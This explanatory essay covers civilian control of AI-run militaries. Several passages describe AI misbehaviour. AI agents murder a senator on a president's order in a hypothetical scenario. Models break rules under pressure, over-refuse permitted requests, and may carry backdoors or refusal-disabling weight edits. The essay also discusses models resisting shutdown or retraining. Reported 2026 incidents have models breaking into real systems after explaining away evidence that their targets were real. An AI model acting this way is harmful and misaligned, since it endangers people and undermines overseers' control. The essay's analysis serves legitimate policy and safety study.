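# Civilian Control of AI-Operated Armed Forces

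## Civilian control and what changes when AI runs the force

Civilian control of the military means that civilian leaders decide on the use of force and the military carries out their decisions, including mistaken ones. But soldiers hold the weapons, so if a general staff ignored a president or a parliament, the politicians could not physically force it to obey. Scholars of civil-military relations, a field that took shape in the late 1950s, try to explain why officers usually obey anyway. Most of their explanations rely on human traits, such as officers' pride in their profession or fear of dismissal.

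An AI-operated force is an armed force in which AI systems do most of the staff work and run most of the units, with few or no human officers between those systems and civilian leaders. No state has one, but armed forces already give AI systems a growing share of officers' work. This raises the question of which explanations of civilian control would still hold if AI systems replaced most officers.

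### The civil-military problem

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the problem its standard wording in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), which asks how a state can have armed forces that are "strong enough to do anything the civilians ask" yet never go beyond what civilians have authorized. These goals conflict because an army that can defeat a foreign power can usually also seize its own capital. A government can reduce that danger by denying its army money and weapons, but then the army can do little to protect it from anyone else.

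*A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Jessica Blankshain, 2020) describes dangers short of a coup that Feaver saw in the same coercive power: a military can drain a society of resources, drag it into wars it does not want, or resist civilian direction and pursue its own interests. Hardly anyone expects a coup in the United States, where the practical concern is resistance. According to the historian Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, officers can choose which options reach the president, tailor their advice, predict nasty consequences, leak to the press or go to friends in Congress. They can also carry out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose, and little of this is demonstrably illegal.

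So obedience to orders is too narrow a test. Blankshain also reports that, according to Lindsay Cohn, another political scientist, the literature largely agrees on three conditions for civilian control: civilians must have the institutions and authority to give orders, they must be free of undue influence when they decide what to order, and the military must obey. With AI, undue influence deserves as much attention as obedience. If a system carried out every order exactly but had also written the briefings on which the orders were based, civilians might still not be in control.

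Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, doubts that the armed forces deserve this much attention. The field presumes that the military is the main institution able to coerce a whole society. Brooks argues that this is no longer true, because cyberattacks, disinformation, AI and the manipulation of financial markets give similar power to companies, small groups and even individuals. If Brooks is right, a democracy could control its armed forces perfectly and still fall to somebody else. It would then have reason to worry about these other actors too, but little reason to worry less about the military, whose destructive power Brooks still calls fearsome.

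### The right to be wrong

Officers know more about war than the politicians who command them, but democratic theory holds that they should carry out even orders they believe to be mistaken. The public delegates authority to a government, which delegates some of it to the military, and greater expertise does not give the military authority over the government. In Feaver's words, which Blankshain quotes, civilians who are less expert "are still rightfully in charge". Scholars call this the civilians' "right to be wrong". *No Right to Be Wrong*, an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, describes it as the right of politicians and officials who answer to the public, rather than senior officers, to decide when to use force and to set military strategy.

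One argument for the principle is that military training gives nobody special authority to judge whether a war is worth fighting, which depends on how its harm and expense compare with everything else a society wants. Voters can also remove a politician who judges badly, but not a general. And an army that obeyed only wise orders would have to decide which orders were wise, so it would be governing. Samuel Huntington, one of the founders of the field, accepted that an officer must implement a state decision even if it "runs violently counter to his military judgment" (quoted in Blankshain). In most democracies, however, officers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders.

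The American public does not much believe in civilian control. The 2019 survey behind *No Right to Be Wrong* found that Americans were extraordinarily deferential to the military's judgment on when to use force, and that Democrats hoped officers would act as a check on a president they detested. If that is typical, the norm of civilian control depends more on the officers and officials who absorb it at work than on voters who would punish a breach. An AI-operated force would have to acquire the norm some other way.

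The argument holds however wide the gap in expertise is. An AI system that forecast campaigns better than any living general would have no better claim than a general to decide whether to fight one. But it would make the right to be wrong much harder to use. A minister who overrules a general is backing one human judgment against another, and generals have often been wrong. Overruling a system with a long record of being right would take more nerve and be harder to defend afterwards.

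### Three stages of an AI-operated force

Armed forces could hand over officers' work by degrees, and three stages are worth separating.

1. **AI drafts staff work.** Staff officers gather information, write plans and orders, and keep track of supplies for a commander. At this stage AI produces much of that paper, and human officers read it, sign it and command.
2. **AI plans and directs units under human officers.** A commander states an aim, and AI systems work out who does what and issue the instructions.
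3. **AI fills most officer posts.** Civilian leaders, perhaps with a handful of senior officers, give orders to AI systems that run the rest of the force.

The number of people who can stop an order changes from one stage to the next. In an ordinary army, a president's order passes through many people before it reaches a platoon, and any of them can question it, delay it or refuse. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Risa Brooks describes how AI might remove some of these people. The commander of a carrier strike group might one day simply tell an AI system to "protect the carrier", bypassing the subordinate commanders who coordinate the ship's defense today.

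Some people in the military world want to reach the second stage quickly. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Cody Nichols (2026) urges the Pentagon to organize AI agents into units, qualify them on real missions and put them under human commanders who are accountable for every risk. Nichols's experience comes from a hobby project in which dozens of agents, running on computers in a Maryland basement, buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers can get it. This is some evidence that one person can direct many agents by stating an intention and leaving the details to them, but little evidence of how they would behave when an enemy is trying to deceive them.

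### Where armed forces stand in late 2026

The first stage has arrived, at least in the United States. American service members, civilian defense employees and contractors can use commercial language models through a portal called GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and at the end of August 2026 the Pentagon announced the addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures, which come from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense. He said on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

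Other published counts conflict with Mazol's. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that higher number to a top defense official within two days of Mazol's remarks. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since Fortune (2026) had already printed the 1.7 million figure on September 1. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described all 1.5 million as daily users, three times Mazol's later estimate of near-daily use. Mazol's estimate of half a million near-daily users is probably more useful for judging how far AI has entered staff work, because a total of everyone who has ever logged in includes people who tried it once.

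The tasks are mostly office work, from job descriptions to reports for Congress. By late June, personnel had also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, according to the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). A June article in Fortune (2026) judged that it was still unclear how good the results were. Mazol said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks, where staff work is closer to operations.

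The Maven Smart System is already there. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 so that software could pick out objects in surveillance footage that analysts had no time to watch. Palantir, a data company, supplies the platform. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen explain how a strike proceeds in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank:

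- Computer-vision models scan live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
- Human analysts review and validate the labels.
- A user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the available means of striking it, using constraints such as time, distance and fuel.
- The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effect on the same system.

Language models can answer plain-English questions about all this data, look for patterns over time and propose courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this when the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, and the company and the Pentagon disagreed bitterly over the terms of its use.

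Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, according to CSIS. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about one target every four minutes, around the clock. Many people worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at a given target, but it is fair to ask how good the human check was at that pace.

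Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September, by Mazol's count. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, now use the system, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. The Marine Corps has offered accounts since October 1 to authorized personnel at every level of the commands it covers, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026). NATO's own version reached full operational capability on June 22, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026).

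For civilian control, the size of the targeting staff matters more. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which CSIS says is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used roughly 20. An exercise is easier than a war, and computing had made two decades of ordinary progress since the invasion. Even so, the corps had about 99% fewer people who might have noticed something wrong or objected to it.

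This is only the beginning of the second stage, because Maven makes recommendations and a person orders the strike. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defense official said that people who watched a Pentagon demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. AI's role could be larger or smaller than this suggests. Much of the public evidence comes from officials and a vendor with something to promote, and in August several sources cautioned DefenseScoop (2026) that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about progress beyond fragmented deployments.

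No armed force has reached the third stage, so nobody can test a theory of civilian control on a real AI-operated force. The available cases are either partial, such as AI doing one piece of an officer's job, or analogies, such as human soldiers hesitating over an order or AI models playing out a crisis in a simulation.

### What an AI model is, for this purpose

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train it with a program that adjusts the weights, over enormous amounts of text and many practice tasks, until the model's output is closer to what they reward. Because developers do not write the resulting behavior as a list of rules, training can leave habits that no one intended and that testers may miss. The rest of the model's behavior comes from instructions, the text that sets out its role and what it may and may not do. A model with tools, memory and a planning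 loop becomes an agent, as Nichols explains, and can act as well as answer.

Copies of a model are identical. They may answer differently, because they receive different instructions and inputs and because their output usually involves some chance, but whatever training put into one copy is in all of them. Career military officers also share training, standards, a promotion system and an identity, but they differ as individuals. A plotter among them has to win over colleagues one at a time, and any of them may refuse or inform. In a force that runs on a single model, every unit would share any hidden flaw, as well as any well-founded refusal to fire on civilians.

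Whoever controls the weights and the computers that run them can also alter all the copies at once, by retraining the model and replacing the old weights. That could be the developer, another vendor, a defense ministry, or even a single unit, since Nichols wants units to control their own models. Copies that are cut off from the network keep the old version until somebody reaches them.

A model has no career, pension or family, so it has no promotion to lose and no relatives in a crowd it might confront. Because it learned from human writing, it can write like an officer who has these things, but that does not show that it has anything at stake. Its record also differs from an officer's. Nichols cites test results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, then failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An army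 that promotes a good major to colonel assumes that competence in one job carries over to the next, which is a risky assumption to make about a model.

### Three questions for each theory

Scholars have offered at least ten accounts of why militaries obey civilian leaders or fail to. Samuel Huntington emphasized professional ethics, Peter Feaver monitoring and punishment, Morris Janowitz ties to society, Rebecca Schiff agreement with citizens, Samuel Finer the motive and opportunity for coups, and Eliot Cohen an unequal dialogue between civilian leaders and officers. Other accounts focus on purges and coup-proofing, organizational self-interest, private suppliers of force, and divided civilian principals. Three questions apply to each account: what mechanism produces obedience, what it assumes about human beings, and whether the documented case suggests that the mechanism survives without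 them.

For example, the threat of losing a pension gives a general a financial reason to obey, because the general will grow old and need the money. The same threat would not work on an AI model in the general's post, because a model does not age or need retirement income.

The last question is hard because an AI-operated force would still have people who train the model, write its standing instructions, and can shut it down. These people do have careers and pensions, so a mechanism that fails completely on the model might still work on them. Civilian control would then depend on a few engineers and administrators whom no theory of civil-military relations was designed to cover.

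## Control through professional ethics, tested on AI trained to obey the law

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that officers obey because they are professionals, like doctors and lawyers, and that soldiers who take pride in their work do not want to govern. Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the US Army War College, wrote that the book "has defined civil-military relations for generations of military professionals".

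This explanation rests on an ethic rather than on careers or family ties, and developers can already train something like an ethic into a model.

### Huntington's bargain

Huntington looked for three marks of a profession. Officers have an expertise, the "management of violence", which takes a career to learn. They are responsible to society, their client, and may use their skill only for purposes it approves. They also have a corporate identity. They train together, set their own standards, decide whom to promote and see themselves as a body apart from civilians.

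Huntington used these marks to argue that civilians should leave officers alone in their own field. Civilian leaders decide when and why to use force, and the military plans and runs the operations. Without interference, officers can concentrate on getting good at operations and judge one another by competence rather than political connections. This strengthens the profession, and members of a strong profession come to see politics as outside their job. They will therefore serve any legitimate government. Huntington called this arrangement objective control.

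Under subjective control, a ruling group makes the military share its politics, for example by giving commands to its own supporters. China's Communist Party controls its army in broadly this way. Huntington objected that civilians are never a single group, so subjective control strengthens one party or class against the rest. It also tends to produce worse soldiers, since loyalty counts for more than skill. Huntington expected objective control to produce an army that was both obedient and good at fighting.

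Huntington made one exception to the officer's duty to carry out mistaken decisions. If a politician ordered something militarily absurd, with no political implications at all, then "the existence of professional standards justifies military disobedience". The exception may be small, because few wartime orders lack political implications. But the officer has to judge whether an order falls under it, which is hard to reconcile with a civilian right to be wrong.

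### Brooks's critique and the defenders' reply

Risa Brooks argues in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (*International Security*, 2020) that Huntington's norms can weaken the civilian control they are supposed to secure. Brooks accepts that they give the American military a baseline of nonpartisanship, deference and tactical skill. But officers who consider themselves apolitical by definition can fail to notice when they are acting politically, for example by resigning in protest, which makes the disputed policy harder for the president to pursue. In the late 1990s, 28 percent of veterans who had served at senior levels thought it appropriate for an officer to leave the service over an unwise order. By 2013 the figure was 63 percent, and 23 percent thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order even at the risk of a court-martial.

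Autonomy can also make soldiers resent supervision and politicians neglect it. Brooks cites Donald Trump's first term, when he let commanders decide on many raids and air strikes, and the command in Afghanistan stopped regularly assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled. Autonomy also harms strategy. General Stanley McChrystal pressed Barack Obama for more troops in Afghanistan in 2009. Ten years later, McChrystal explained that the war was the civilians' responsibility, but that as a "technician" he had needed the troops to reach operational objectives. If every general reasons like this, nobody with military knowledge asks whether the operations will achieve what the politicians want.

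Huntington's defenders blame civilians for breaking the bargain. The political scientist Michael Desch argued in 2007 that the Bush administration did harm in Iraq by overriding professional military advice, and he wanted to restore the old division of labor. Defenders can also argue that a general who resigns to block a policy is violating Huntington's norms. But Huntington defined professionals partly by their staying out of politics, which weakens this reply, because under that definition no political act by an officer could count against the theory.

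### AI that refuses illegal orders

Legal scholars have proposed something close to a professional ethic for AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents with government power should refuse to break the law, even when their principals, the people they work for, order it. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are just as loyal but treat the law only as a source of risk to their principals. A henchman may obey most laws most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid getting caught, but it commits a crime when the benefit to its principal outweighs the risk.

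The contrast comes from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. H. L. A. Hart, a British philosopher of law, described an "internal point of view", from which a rule is itself a reason to act. Huntington's ideal officer is much closer to Hart's description. O'Keefe and colleagues claim only that developers can design an AI system to act as if it held the internal point of view, not that it can truly hold it. The main attraction, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), is that an agent with this disposition would comply even where it faced no sanction.

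Sanctions on government officials are often weak. Officials enjoy various immunities from lawsuits, and a president can pardon subordinates who commit federal crimes. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that the scholars who met at Cambridge to discuss the proposal disagreed about much of it, but few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

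The proposal requires the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Hernandez Delgado's critical assessment, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), calls this the proposal's central innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure exactly which laws the duties should cover, but give priority to the core of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in a sensitive post would first have to demonstrate that it follows these laws. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress make this demonstration a condition of funding.

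A language model can read a statute and reason about it, so developers would not need to write the laws into software as fixed rules. They would train the model to check planned actions against the law, refuse illegal ones, and consult human lawyers in hard cases. One existing method that could help is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against written principles and its choices then serve as training data.

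The main difficulty is getting a model to keep obeying the law when a user asks it to do otherwise. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques often fail and offer no strong guarantee. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add two worries that would be serious in an army. A model might obey the law only while someone is watching, and it might contain a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches the constraint off.

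### A president orders a killing

Countries differ on which orders a soldier must or may refuse. Grimal and Pollard report in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that an American soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful. Germany also requires that orders respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. A developer would have to choose between such standards, and a vendor that supplied both armies might need two versions of its model.

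O'Keefe and colleagues test their idea on an order that would fail either standard. In their scenario, set in 2032, President Palmer is behind Senator Stephens in several swing states and would much rather run against Stephens's running mate. Some of Palmer's AI military advisers can send orders directly down the chain of command in case the secretary of defense can't be reached. Through one of them, the president secretly orders "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents that specializes in sensitive cyber operations, to kill Stephens. The agents look up the senator's travel plans, hack the self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan, killing everyone on board. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

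The killing would be murder under American military law and an unlawful attack on a civilian under the law of war. It would be illegal even if the president could not be prosecuted, a possibility Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised in her 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential immunity. Human soldiers would have a duty to refuse the order and could expect a murder charge if they obeyed it. AI henchmen would have no such duty and no charge to fear. Law-following agents could stop the plot at two points, because the adviser should refuse to pass on the order and the cyber team should refuse to carry it out.

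This is an easy case, since no honest reading of the law permits the order. A cleverer president would divide the work into tasks that are not plainly illegal. One agent could look up the senator's route for a security review, another could test the bus's software for weaknesses, and a third could write code in a foreign group's style for a training exercise. The president could also attach a secret memo stating that the senator was directing an armed attack on the country. Such tricks work on human subordinates too, but officers talk to one another and read the news. Whether AI agents could work out the plan would depend on what their operators let them see and share.

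### Trained-in codes and the marks of a profession

AI companies already train codes of conduct into their models. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude instructed it to prefer the answer least associated with illegal activity. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, required them to comply with applicable laws. In a much longer constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic compared Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and told it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

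Expertise is the easiest of Huntington's three marks for a model to match. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82 percent of the time on a standard test, and models have improved greatly since. Responsibility is harder to match because, although a code can state a model's duty to society, a model can't be sent to prison for breaching it, as an officer can. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article on the future of the Australian Army, takes the usual military position that AI is "a tool, not a moral agent", so the commander remains accountable for whatever it does.

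Copies of a model have no corporate identity. They do not admit new members, expel bad ones or set their own standards. The developer's staff does all of that. The chief of the Australian Army, by contrast, counts self-regulation among the pillars of the profession.

### How well models keep to the rules

No public test shows how a model would respond to an unlawful order in a real military unit, but civilian tests give some idea. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave twelve language models the role of a company's purchasing chatbot and a regulation to follow, then examined what made them break it. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance rates differed by up to 46 percentage points. Managers' demands, financial incentives, pressure from employees and information about how peers had fared each caused large failures across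 the twelve models.

Stating the penalty for a violation could make a violation more likely, because a model could then treat the duty as optional and accept the penalty if the violation seemed worth it. Some models treated the regulation as binding whatever its wording, as if they took Hart's internal point of view. Others, rather like Holmes's bad man, gave way when the penalty was low or the rule did not sound like a command. Putting the rule in a model's instructions did not ensure that the model would treat it as binding.

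Purchasing rules are much more mundane than a ban on murder, and developers work harder to prevent AI from helping with murder, so these failures are weak evidence of how AI would respond to President Palmer's order. They are more relevant to orders that a government is likelier to give, such as searching private records without a warrant because a minister wants results by morning. A manager's demand was the closest thing in the experiment to an order from above, and it often got the AI to break the rules.

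Models can also refuse too much. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which refused 85 to 99 percent of forbidden requests, depending on the test, but complied with only 71 to 85 percent of permitted ones. The tests concerned what text the model should write, not which orders it should follow, and newer models may do better on both counts. Still, an army could not work with a staff that refused 15 percent of its lawful orders, and training a model to refuse less might also lead it to obey more unlawful ones.

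### Who can rewrite the ethic

Officers learn their ethic from instructors, comrades and superiors over many years, and they defend it as a group. A government that wants a different ethic has to dismiss, promote or persuade them one at a time, usually in public. A change to a model's weights can reach the whole force at once and does not necessarily require much skill. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a small edit to the weights of open chat models could disable most of their refusals while leaving their other abilities largely intact.

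Huntington's mechanism fails for AI trained to obey the law, even if the model's code of conduct is identical to an officer's. If objective control works, it is because professionals value running their own affairs and become more professional when civilians let them. Leaving a model alone does not strengthen its training. Civilians who handed operations to law-following AI on Huntington's terms would give up supervision without making the AI more professional.

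Control might also become subjective without anyone noticing. A government could retrain its forces to favor the ruling party or to obey one person above the law, and the officers who might once have objected would no longer be there. O'Keefe and colleagues want a demonstration before deployment that the model follows the law. That demonstration would therefore have to be repeated after every retraining, and someone other than the government that ordered the retraining would have to judge it.

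### Who decides what is lawful

Even if nobody tampers with the model, someone has to decide what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to moral values as a constraint on AI partly because courts can resolve disputes about it. But a court may take months to rule on a strike that takes minutes. Until it rules, the model can follow the government's reading of the law or its own. If it follows the government's, a president who wants to give an illegal order needs only a lawyer willing to call it legal. If it follows its own, software can overrule the elected commander in chief. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as an open question whether requiring AI to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, although they think there are good arguments that it would not.

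An AI that refuses orders could threaten civilian control. In an ordinary army, a major who wrongly refuses an order delays it only until someone else takes over. If one model runs every unit, a single misreading of the law could stop the whole force. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could also provoke one, for instance by faking signs of civilians around a missile launcher.

The danger grows with the range of orders a model may refuse. Grimal and Pollard want future AI to reject even some orders that comply with the law of war, if it detects revenge or another human failing behind them. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake. The comparison is awkward because, as they note, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. A force built to their design would also take away civilians'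 right to be wrong, since it would refuse lawful orders it judged to be mistakes.

An AI that can only refuse to take part in a crime has less power than one that can stop others from committing it. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone above My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people in 1968. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed to protect the villagers and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if the soldiers opened fire. Probasco and Jang would call a drone that only urged the soldiers to stop a "coach", and one that threatened to shoot them an "enforcer". Law-following AI need not be either, because its basic duty is to keep its own actions legal. If it refuses an order in an army full of human soldiers, the commander can ask many other people to carry it out. But in an AI-operated force there may be nobody else to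 ask, in which case the refusal amounts to a veto.

The damage would be limited under a narrow rule that has the model refuse only clearly illegal orders, report each refusal, and not obstruct anyone else. The model would then refuse President Palmer's order and leave decisions about foolish but lawful wars to politicians. The rule would not settle who can override a refusal. If the president can, the rule gives no protection against the president, and if nobody can, the model's mistakes stand until someone retrains it. A judge or a committee of legislators could hold the power instead, but civilian control would then depend on them at least as much as on the model's ethics.

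## Control through monitoring and punishment, tested on the AI security incidents of 2026

Civilians who do not trust professional ethics to keep soldiers obedient can monitor them and punish those who disobey. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver built a theory of civil-military relations on this idea. He argued that before deciding whether to obey, officers consider whether civilians would catch and punish them for disobeying, whereas Huntington thought officers obey because they are professionals.

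Monitoring suits AI well, since a computer can record everything a model does. Punishment is much harder to apply.

### Working and shirking

Feaver took the framework from economics, where it describes an owner who hires a manager and cannot see everything the manager does. Civilian leaders are the principal and the military is the agent. The agent works when it does what civilians want, and shirks when it follows its own preferences instead. The word "shirking" is slightly misleading, because a general who works hard on a war plan the president never asked for is also shirking. Most of the tactics on Richard Kohn's list, such as tailored advice and leaks to the press, count as shirking, and a coup is the extreme case.

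Civilians move first, deciding what they want done and how closely to monitor it. They can write detailed rules of engagement and have their own staff review the plans, or they can leave officers alone and rely on journalists and rival services to report problems. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the more monitoring costs, the less intrusive it is likely to be. Officers then decide whether to work or shirk, depending on how far their preferences differ from the civilians' and how likely civilians are to catch and punish them. If civilians discover shirking, they decide whether to punish it, for example by forcing a general to retire or cutting a service's budget.

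### The Cold War and the 1990s

Huntington feared in 1957 that a liberal society would not support the military it needed against the Soviet Union, and he hoped that Americans would become more conservative. Feaver was puzzled that the United States prevailed in the Cold War, and that its officers mostly obeyed, even though civilians never adopted objective control by many of Huntington's own indicators. Civilians interfered a great deal in military decisions, and Lyndon Johnson even approved bombing targets in Vietnam.

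Feaver argues that civilians watched officers closely and that officers expected to be punished for shirking. Officers had a famous example in General Douglas MacArthur, whom President Harry Truman dismissed in 1951 after he publicly challenged Truman's policy of keeping the Korean War limited.

For the 1990s, Feaver's model instead predicts intrusive monitoring and shirking at the same time, because monitoring had become easier, officers saw less risk of punishment, and civilians were asking for things that officers did not want to do. Feaver interpreted the quarrels of the Clinton years as an example of this combination.

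Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare General Douglas MacArthur with General Colin Powell, who blocked Bill Clinton's plan to let gay Americans serve openly in the military. They see little doubt that both generals were insubordinate. MacArthur lost his command, but Powell served out his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The threat of punishment does not deter an officer whom the president is too weak politically to punish. Clinton was a new president who had avoided service in Vietnam, and Powell was one of the most admired people in the country.

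The theory is hard to test on such history because nobody can observe how much punishment an officer expects, and inferring it from the officer's obedience makes the explanation circular. The review essay *Agency Theory* discusses Feaver's book alongside a rival theory that Michael Desch published in 1999, which holds that civilian control is weakest when a country faces the least threat. On Desch's account, the Soviet collapse would also explain the friction of the 1990s, without any change in how much punishment officers expected.

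### Norms and service culture

A more basic objection is that most officers do not seem to routinely calculate their odds of dismissal. Many would carry out a policy they disliked even if they were sure nobody would check.

*Principled Agents* (2017) keeps Feaver's framework but adds the cultures of the four American services. Civilian policy is often ambiguous, and each service interprets it according to its own beliefs about its purpose. Two services under the same monitoring and penalties may therefore carry out the same order differently, and both may sincerely believe they are doing what civilians want.

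Feaver's later writing relies more on norms. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, Feaver and Kohn (2021) address generals and admirals who already "recognize and support the principle of civilian control" but have given little thought to how it works. Explaining the principle to these officers makes sense only if understanding it better helps them follow it, since officers who obeyed purely out of fear would not need the explanation.

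A defender of the theory can account for norms by counting them as preferences. An officer who believes in civilian control loses something by shirking, if only self-respect, even when nobody finds out. But the more obedience comes from the officer's beliefs, the less of it can be explained by monitoring and punishment.

### When no amount of monitoring is enough

A single line of arithmetic shows how the parts fit together. It is a simplification, since Feaver's formal model also covers the cost of monitoring and the civilians' own choices. Let s be what the agent gains by shirking, q the chance that civilians detect it, and p the penalty if they do. The agent works when

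s ≤ q × p

Suppose a general would gain 10 units, of whatever the general cares about, by quietly undermining a policy, and the penalty is 40 units. Then q, the share of cases civilians detect, must be at least 10/40, or 25 percent. If the penalty falls to 20, they have to detect half of cases, and if it falls to 10, they have to detect all of them. Below 10 the condition cannot hold, because q cannot exceed 1. With a penalty of 5, a general who is certain to be caught still has a net gain of 5 units.

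The penalty, p, is the one the general expects. If dismissal is a penalty of 40 but the president would carry it out only half the time, p is 20 and the required detection rate doubles to 50 percent. Clinton had this kind of trouble with Powell.

As p approaches zero, so does the right-hand side, however closely civilians watch. The agent then works only if s is zero or less, meaning it gains nothing by shirking because it wants what the civilians want, or at least wants to obey them. Control therefore depends on shared preferences. Monitoring may still let someone stop an act in progress, but it no longer gives the agent a reason to obey.

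### Whether anyone can punish a model

A model has no pension or liberty to lose, so the nearest things to a penalty are retraining and shutdown. Both can end bad behavior, but that does not mean that the threat of them prevents it.

In the formula, successful retraining lowers s because it changes what the model tends to do. It raises p only if the prospect of retraining changes the model's behavior beforehand, which would require the model to treat its own continuation, or that of its present goals, as worth protecting.

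If a model valued its own continuation, a government might be able to deter it by threatening to delete it. But the model would also have a reason to resist correction, and that reason would grow stronger the more it had to lose. Human officers can face this temptation too, for instance when they expect a purge, but a dismissed general in a democracy can usually go home and draw a pension. A model facing deletion would have no life to go back to, and so less reason to give in. A developer who gave a model a wish to survive, so that civilians could threaten it, would also be giving it a motive to disobey.

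Which system the threat would target is also unclear. If a defense ministry deletes one copy of a model, thousands of identical copies may keep running, so a model that cared only about its goals would lose almost nothing. Such a model would lose more if every copy were retrained, but that threat would also give all the copies the same reason to resist.

There is some anecdotal evidence that the threat of shutdown would not deter current AI agents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post about the book of that name, describes groups of agents that escaped their limits at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The agents reportedly investigated their own mortality, and some took self-sacrificial action. The account is only a few lines long, and the three writers have long warned that advanced AI will kill everyone. If the account is accurate, some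 agents can reason about being shut down and still not put their survival first. Threatening such agents with shutdown would do little to control them, though they might also be less inclined to resist correction for their own sake.

### The four incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four began as tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. In these tests, the model has to break into a machine in an invented scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic said that an outside firm, Irregular, ran the environment in the first three cases. The same firm had built the fourth test. The models ran without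 the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. Its written reasoning recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
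- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It found two kinds of misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what developers intend. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

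Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they classified 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way in about 1 percent of its steps. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model became more likely to write that it might be real, but no less likely to go ahead. Telling the model explicitly that a target was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by its original route.

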